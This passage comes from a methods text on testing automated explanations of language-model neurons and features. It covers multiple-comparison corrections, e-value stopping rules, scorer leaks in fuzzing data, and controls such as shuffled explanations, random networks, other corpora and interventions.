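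Another of Chen's plans shows how to handle a pilot. After a pilot comparing two scorers on 40 neurons, Chen fixed the main test and the wording for three possible outcomes, then extended the comparison to 400 neurons. The 400 included the original 40, so Chen also reported the result without them. The new scorer did better on 256 of the 400 neurons and on 232 of the 360 new ones, which is 64% in both cases.

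### Claims about many units

The team needs one test to claim that refinement raises the average score over 200 features. To claim that particular features improved, it needs 200 tests, and about ten of them would give p-values below 0.05 even if refinement did nothing. The analysis plan should state which kind of claim the team will make and how it will correct for the number of tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each feature here would need a p-value below 0.00025. This limits the chance of even one false claim to 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict after the smallest p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

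pᵢ ≤ 0.05 × i / 200,

and accepts that feature and every feature before it. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones.

The oven result, with 24 passages in favour and 6 against, has a two-sided p-value of about 0.0014. It fails the Bonferroni correction for 200 features. It passes Benjamini–Hochberg if at least five other features have p-values as small, because the limit for the sixth-smallest p-value is 0.0015. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use Benjamini–Hochberg when they search for features that respond to a category of prompts.

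Chen leaves most p-values uncorrected and applies Holm's method in a few places. In one comparison of scoring scales, the correction raises a p-value from 0.044 to 0.089, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

If a study plans to claim that the best of several revisions beats the original explanation, its analysis plan should state how often that would happen by chance. With four revisions, as in InterpAgent, the best revision would win 80% of the time if all five explanations were interchangeable. Over 200 features, the win rate would have to exceed about 86% to be clearly better than chance. In a simpler design, the loop selects one revision using its own data, and the final test compares only that revision with the original on sealed passages. The chance win rate is then 50%, counting ties as half a win, and a rate above about 57% is enough.

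### Tests that allow early stopping

A fixed test size can waste money when the answer is already clear, but checking an ordinary test repeatedly as data comes in makes it more likely to give a false positive. If there is no real difference, a team that tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result will wrongly find one about 19% of the time.

E-values allow a team to stop whenever it likes. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the result of a fair bet against that hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a revision is no better than the first explanation. The team starts with 1 and looks only at passages where exactly one of the two explanations is right. It multiplies its total by 1.5 when the revision is right and by 0.5 when the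 first explanation is right. If the revision wins at most half of these passages, the average multiplier is at most

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

The team therefore can't expect to make money if the null hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the total ever reaches 20 to 1/20, however often the team checks.

The loop can carry the total from one round to the next if it draws new passages after fixing each revision:

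| Round | Revision right, first wrong | First right, revision wrong | Multiplier for the round | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 4.27 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 12.81 | 38.97 |

The total passes 20 in the third round, so the team can stop and conclude that at least one revision beat the first explanation. It can't conclude that the third revision did without testing that revision separately. The team may change the size of the bet as it goes, but it must set each bet before seeing the next passage. The passages also have to be independent, so the team should take only one from each document.

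Stopping early still makes the measured gain too high on average, because the team tends to stop after a lucky run. A sealed set gives a better estimate. The team can also use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true value. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest these for anyone who keeps rerunning an agent until the corrected result becomes significant.

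### What a plan can't fix

A team could file ten different plans and publish only the one that fits its results. According to Binney and colleagues, one popular repository lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years and another lets them do so indefinitely. Benchmark organisers could prevent such selective publication by accepting one plan per team before releasing any private scores.

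Fixing too much too early can also make the research worse. An engineer who has never examined a feature doesn't know whether it responds to single words or whole contexts, so can't sensibly choose between fuzzing and detection. The solution is to explore freely on the in-loop data and the tuning units, then freeze the analysis before using the sealed passages and reporting units. If something unexpected happens after that, the team can still change the plan, as long as it reports what changed and why. Planning doesn't seem to make research less creative, at least in psychology and neuroscience. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers and no less creative.

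A plan can also commit a team to a bad measure. If the team planned to test the neuron that activates only on "2000" with five top excerpts and five random ones, the explanation "year 2000 and 2001" would almost certainly pass, even though every hash matched.

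## Detecting errors that a clean holdout misses

A sealed test usually reuses the refinement loop's scorer and passage-building code. Suppose an explanation scores 92% in the loop and 86% on sealed passages. The six-point drop is an estimate of selection inflation. But if another five points come from wording that happens to suit the scorer, or from a clue in how the code cuts passages, both scores will include them, and so will the scores from every later test of the same design.

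### An agent that kept rephrasing

Parkhamchuk and Payne ran into this problem while trying to improve on Delphi. They first checked 50 of Delphi's explanations of features in the model Gemma-2-2B by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature seemed to be about what the model writes next, three were unclear or wordy, and two were false. They then built an agent that could test hypotheses on new sentences, look at weaker activations, amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed, and score its own drafts with Delphi's tools.

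For 27 features, the agent and Delphi were compared with expert researchers who used Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and was the scorer for detection and fuzzing. The embedding score instead turns the explanation and each passage into lists of numbers and measures whether the active passages lie closer to the explanation than the other passages do.

| Measure | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
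|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Features won | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The agent and Delphi scored about the same, and both scored far above the experts. The agent's transcripts suggest how it reached its score. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then tried 45 rephrasings in a row in pursuit of a 2% gain, without investigating further. Luck alone could have produced that gain. The individual scores in the post are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test passages per feature. If any two rephrasings differed in correctness on one passage in 20, the best of 45 equally good ones would score about 2.5 points too high (2.21 × √(0.05/400)).

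In several runs, the agent found a correct explanation partway through and replaced it with a worse one. It rarely amplified features, because the results didn't help its detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. Part of the script's lead probably comes from choosing the explanation by the same scores used to report its performance, since the post doesn't mention a separate final test. Testing on new passages would remove that part, but if Haiku still did the scoring, the scores would still favour explanations in a style Haiku can apply easily.

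### Did the scorer fail, or the human explanations?

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations were better and scored lower because of it. The experts had tried to cover the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strong ones. Covering them takes qualifications, which the scorer seemed to handle poorly. But the experts' explanations may instead have predicted activations less well. This possibility deserves serious consideration because the judgement that their explanations were better rests mainly on the team's own criteria.

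One feature strongly supports the authors' view. Delphi explained it as the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% at detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every passage containing "so far" fits both explanations, so a scorer that applied the human one literally would lose points only on inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date". Random text has few of those, so most of the 38-point gap must come from how the scorer handled the wording.

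For another feature, by contrast, a low detection score is fair. The expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. The expert may well be right about what the feature does in the model, but the explanation gives little help in recognising which passages activate it.

A third human-written explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%. An uninformative explanation should score about 50%, so either the scorer applied this one backwards or the explanation was systematically wrong. The team's manual tests supported the explanation.

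The embedding scores also support the authors' view. The experts trailed Delphi by 27 points on detection and 20 on fuzzing, but by only 1.6 on the embedding score. An explanation with little information about the active passages should have scored badly there too. However, embeddings may give a high score to any text that names roughly the right topic, and the 1.6-point gap is hard to interpret without a score for deliberately wrong explanations.

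Wording can affect an explanation's score. Van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased explanations and rescored them. For fuzzing, only 24% to 27% of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, compared with 82% to 93% for detection and 86% to 93% for simulation. That makes fuzzing a poor choice for comparing styles of explanation. The detection result is also slight evidence against attributing the experts' detection scores to the scorer, though paraphrasing a typical machine-written explanation changes it much less than replacing it with a long, qualified human one.

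Both readings are probably partly right. An inexpensive experiment that could help separate them is to rewrite each expert's explanation as one plain sentence with the same coverage, and have both Haiku and some people use it to classify the same passages. If the plain version scores much higher with Haiku but not with people, the problem was the scorer.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also treat the experts' low scores as weak evidence of a limit on how good explanations can be, because many features may have no clean one-sentence description. That seems plausible for some features. The best score from any method averaged 91.6% on five features that depended heavily on a single token, and 76.7% on five with widely spread activations. But the experts' results add little support, because scores can't show how good an explanation could be if the scorer can't apply it.

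### Fuzzing scores without an explanation

The way a program builds test passages can also reveal the correct answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia's code cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, and that activation falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The code then marks the strongly active tokens, so the ninth is almost always marked. For inactive passages, it chooses the marks at random but resets the random number generator to the same seed every time, so the marks fall in the same places in every inactive passage and almost never on the ninth token. A similar reset caused the overlap in Delphi.

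Chen's rule ignores the explanation and the text, and returns yes if the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) was 0.979. The language-model scorers, which were given the explanations, reached 0.838.

The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the code and had to infer which version of it Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions were random, the rule would still score 0.880, but it would no longer clearly beat the scorers in run-by-run comparisons. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on the guess. Inactive passages got 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and the counting rule scored 0.969, so the main finding holds even if the exact figure of 0.979 is wrong.

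Other data sets contain different clues. The scores below are balanced accuracies, except for OpenAI's, which are correlations:

| Data | Clue | Rule using only the clue | Language-model scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Mark on the ninth token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 27 newer runs on Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi's current default | A fixed position that always has a mark in inactive passages | 0.978 | Not measured |
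| OpenAI's simulation data, 400 neurons | The five most active excerpts come first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

Scorers may not use a clue that is present in the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's excerpts, so it couldn't have used that order as a clue. Among the features Chen checked in Neuronpedia's runs, the ninth-token clue pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 passages per scorer, and the scorers usually judged those correctly. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting marks worked well, which is weak evidence that they used the count. Chen's planned ranking test didn't show that the position clue changed the order of features, and scores on stored and natural passages still had a correlation of 0.71 after allowing for the clue.

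The absolute score is still hard to interpret. A fuzzing score of 0.84 doesn't look like good evidence for an explanation when a rule that doesn't use the explanation scores 0.98.

A refinement loop has more chances to exploit such a clue than a single explanation does. One of its candidates might include "usually the central word of the passage". A scorer using this phrase would do better on every new passage from the same code, so the phrase would pass both selection and a sealed test. Fine-tuned scorers are at particular risk. Chen trained a small scorer on stored passages and got a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same scorer trained without explanations reached 0.438. On natural passages without the position clue, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

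### The order of the checks

Five checks can reveal errors that a held-out test shares with the refinement loop. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work, since they also determine whether the later results are informative. For example, a high score from a second scorer is uninformative if a rule that doesn't use the explanation can match it.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
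| 1. Score the test with rules that ignore the explanation | A rule matches or beats the scorer |
| 2. Give each unit another unit's explanation | The score stays well above chance |
| 3. Use a scorer that played no part in the loop | Most of the gain from refinement disappears |
| 4. Test on text from another corpus | The final explanation loses more than the first one |
| 5. Intervene on the unit | The effect is no larger than for a random unit |

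### Rules that ignore the explanation

Useful rules to try could use the position or number of marks, the length of a passage, or its place in the file. The team should choose the best rule on in-loop passages and then test it on the sealed ones, because choosing it on the sealed passages would inflate its score.

Chen gives a limit for any rule that sees only the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV).

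The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between how often any group of mark patterns occurs in active passages and how often it occurs in inactive ones. If the ninth token has a mark in 96% of active passages and in no inactive ones, TV is at least 0.96, and a rule using only the marks can reach 98% accuracy. If the marks follow the same pattern in both groups, TV is 0 and every such rule gets 50%. A program could bring TV to 0 by giving each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen active one. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it. To remove the position clue, Chen cut natural passages at random points so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere.

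Simulation needs one more rule. Suppose the oven feature has the explanation "recipes", and the scorer predicts the same activation for every token in a recipe and zero elsewhere. The score can be quite good even though the explanation gives no idea which tokens matter. Chen separates the two parts of the correlation like this:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within passages and r_b is the correlation between passage averages. The shares of variance that lie between passages are η² for the true activations and η̂² for the predictions. A scorer that predicted each passage's true average for every token in it would get a correlation of exactly η. On OpenAI's data, this averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160, so predictions can score respectably on those data without distinguishing between tokens within a passage. A refinement that raises only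 the between-passage term improves only the description of the topic.

### Shuffled explanations and random networks

Swapping explanations between features tests whether the scorer uses them. On the natural passages, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation over 49 features was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The best fixed-position rule shared by all the features scored 0.015, so both models were using the explanations.

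Two other models failed the check on OpenAI's neurons, scoring no better with the right explanations (0.012 and 0.000) than with shuffled ones. A team that used either model to guide a refinement loop would select explanations almost entirely by noise.

A random swap is an easy test to pass, because an explanation about football won't fit a feature for oven temperatures. Swapping in "cooking times" would be a harder test of whether the explanation is specific enough. The team can also test a single phrase, such as a suspicious remark that a loop has added to one explanation, by adding it to fifty others. If the scores of those explanations also rise, the remark probably raises scores because of how the scorer works, not because it describes the unit.

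Researchers can also randomise the network that contains the units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on trained Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

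The explanations of the random networks could still be accurate, because many of those features responded to only one token or a few, such as "papers" or "trainers", which is easy to describe. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but the average score hardly reflected this. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

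In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A team could also run its refinement loop on a randomised model. If refinement raised scores there as much as in the trained model, most of the gain might come from naming tokens more exactly. That would still be an improvement, but a less interesting one than discovering abstract concepts.

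### A scorer the loop never used

The second scorer should come from a different model family and, if possible, do a different task. For example, it could use detection if the loop used fuzzing. Suppose that, on the same 300 sealed passages, refinement raises the oven explanation's score from 80% to 90% with the loop's scorer but only from 78% to 81% with the new one. Then about seven of the ten points were probably specific to the first scorer.

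The comparison has to use gains rather than raw scores because scorers differ in ability. Jev and the open model gave the same explanations very different scores on the same passages. If the second scorer can't do better than its own shuffled control, its results can't be used in the comparison.

Vague wording is a common reason for two scorers to disagree. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's neuron explanations. One explanation mentioned pizza and related food items, which could mean pizza ingredients or Italian food in general. Each scorer has to apply one reading, and a refinement loop will keep the vague phrase if its own scorer applies the right one. An easy way to check for this is to have another model paraphrase the explanation and then score the paraphrase, preferably with detection because fuzzing scores change so much between paraphrases.

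Agreement between two language models is limited evidence that an explanation is correct, because the models were trained on similar text and may share biases. People can check a small sample by using the explanation to pick out active passages. If they can't do this but both models can, the explanation probably depends on associations the models share rather than on the ordinary meaning of its words.

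### Other corpora and deliberate counterexamples

A refinement loop can find a pattern that holds in its own corpus but not in others. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT whose most strongly activating sentences suggested song titles in one data set, something else in a second, and yet another concept in a third, which was made up of books. A loop run on only one of these data sets would have refined an explanation specific to that data set and confirmed it on held-out text from the same source.

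As in the round-by-round experiment, the first explanation can serve as the baseline. If its score drops two points on the new corpus and the final explanation's score drops ten, refinement probably fitted the explanation to the original corpus.

Ordinary text from any corpus may contain too few difficult cases, as the "2000 and 2001" example showed, so the team should also write some. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether scoring measures respond to missing or extra labels. Explanations that are too broad produce extra labels, which detection often misses when all the inactive passages are random.

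In an early example of writing text to match the explanation, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's best-scoring explanations were often wrong. A neuron explained as responding to colour words activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Another, explained as responding to four-digit years, activated on 1959 but not on 2003. The explanations were still far better than randomly paired ones, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.00 on a measure that combines both kinds of error.

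In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to detect reasoning, selecting the 100 per setting that best separated worked solutions from ordinary web text. Fresh samples of both kinds of text would have confirmed the label "reasoning". But worked solutions are also full of words like "wait" and "let", so to test whether the features were responding to particular words, the researchers inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, and 23% to 66% showed a large effect. The first range includes small effects and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, so it is probably a little too high.

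For 248 features that passed, Gemini 3 Pro tried to write non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. None met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. That standard is very strict, since the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and then judged the result itself. Many good explanations might fail it, and the study would be more convincing if it had included features with known meanings for comparison. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features.

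A simple counterexample for the oven feature would be "Rotate the panel 180 degrees". If the feature is strongly active there, "oven temperatures" is too narrow. The team should write these sentences after settling on an explanation, and write new ones if it later revises the explanation.

### Interventions on the unit

An explanation can predict a unit's activations perfectly even if the model makes little use of that unit. This matters if someone wants to edit the model or claims to know how it reaches an answer. Huang and colleagues tested for this use by copying activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, copying the neuron's value from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

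On most tasks, neurons chosen for their explanations changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons explained as responding to numbers did better than random, but worse than neurons chosen for their correlation with the concept. No single neuron changed the answer on its own in any task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most correlated with the concept produced about 80% of the effect, so the information was present but spread over hundreds of neurons. These results concern neurons and explanations from 2023, and SAE features may do better.

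Interventions can also find explanations that activation scores miss. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are best described by their effect on the model's output, and that automated methods get all of these wrong. Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring, which evaluates an explanation by the effects of changing the feature. They report that it explains features other methods can't.

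An engineer could check the oven feature by amplifying it while the model continues neutral sentences such as "Set it to" and counting how often an oven temperature follows. Amplifying several random features in the same way provides a control, and the result is easy to misread without one. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs.

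An intervention that is too strong can also make a test uninformative. Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features and tested the model on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Two of those results are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the amplification probably disrupted the model's answers in general and reveals little about whether the features are involved in reasoning.
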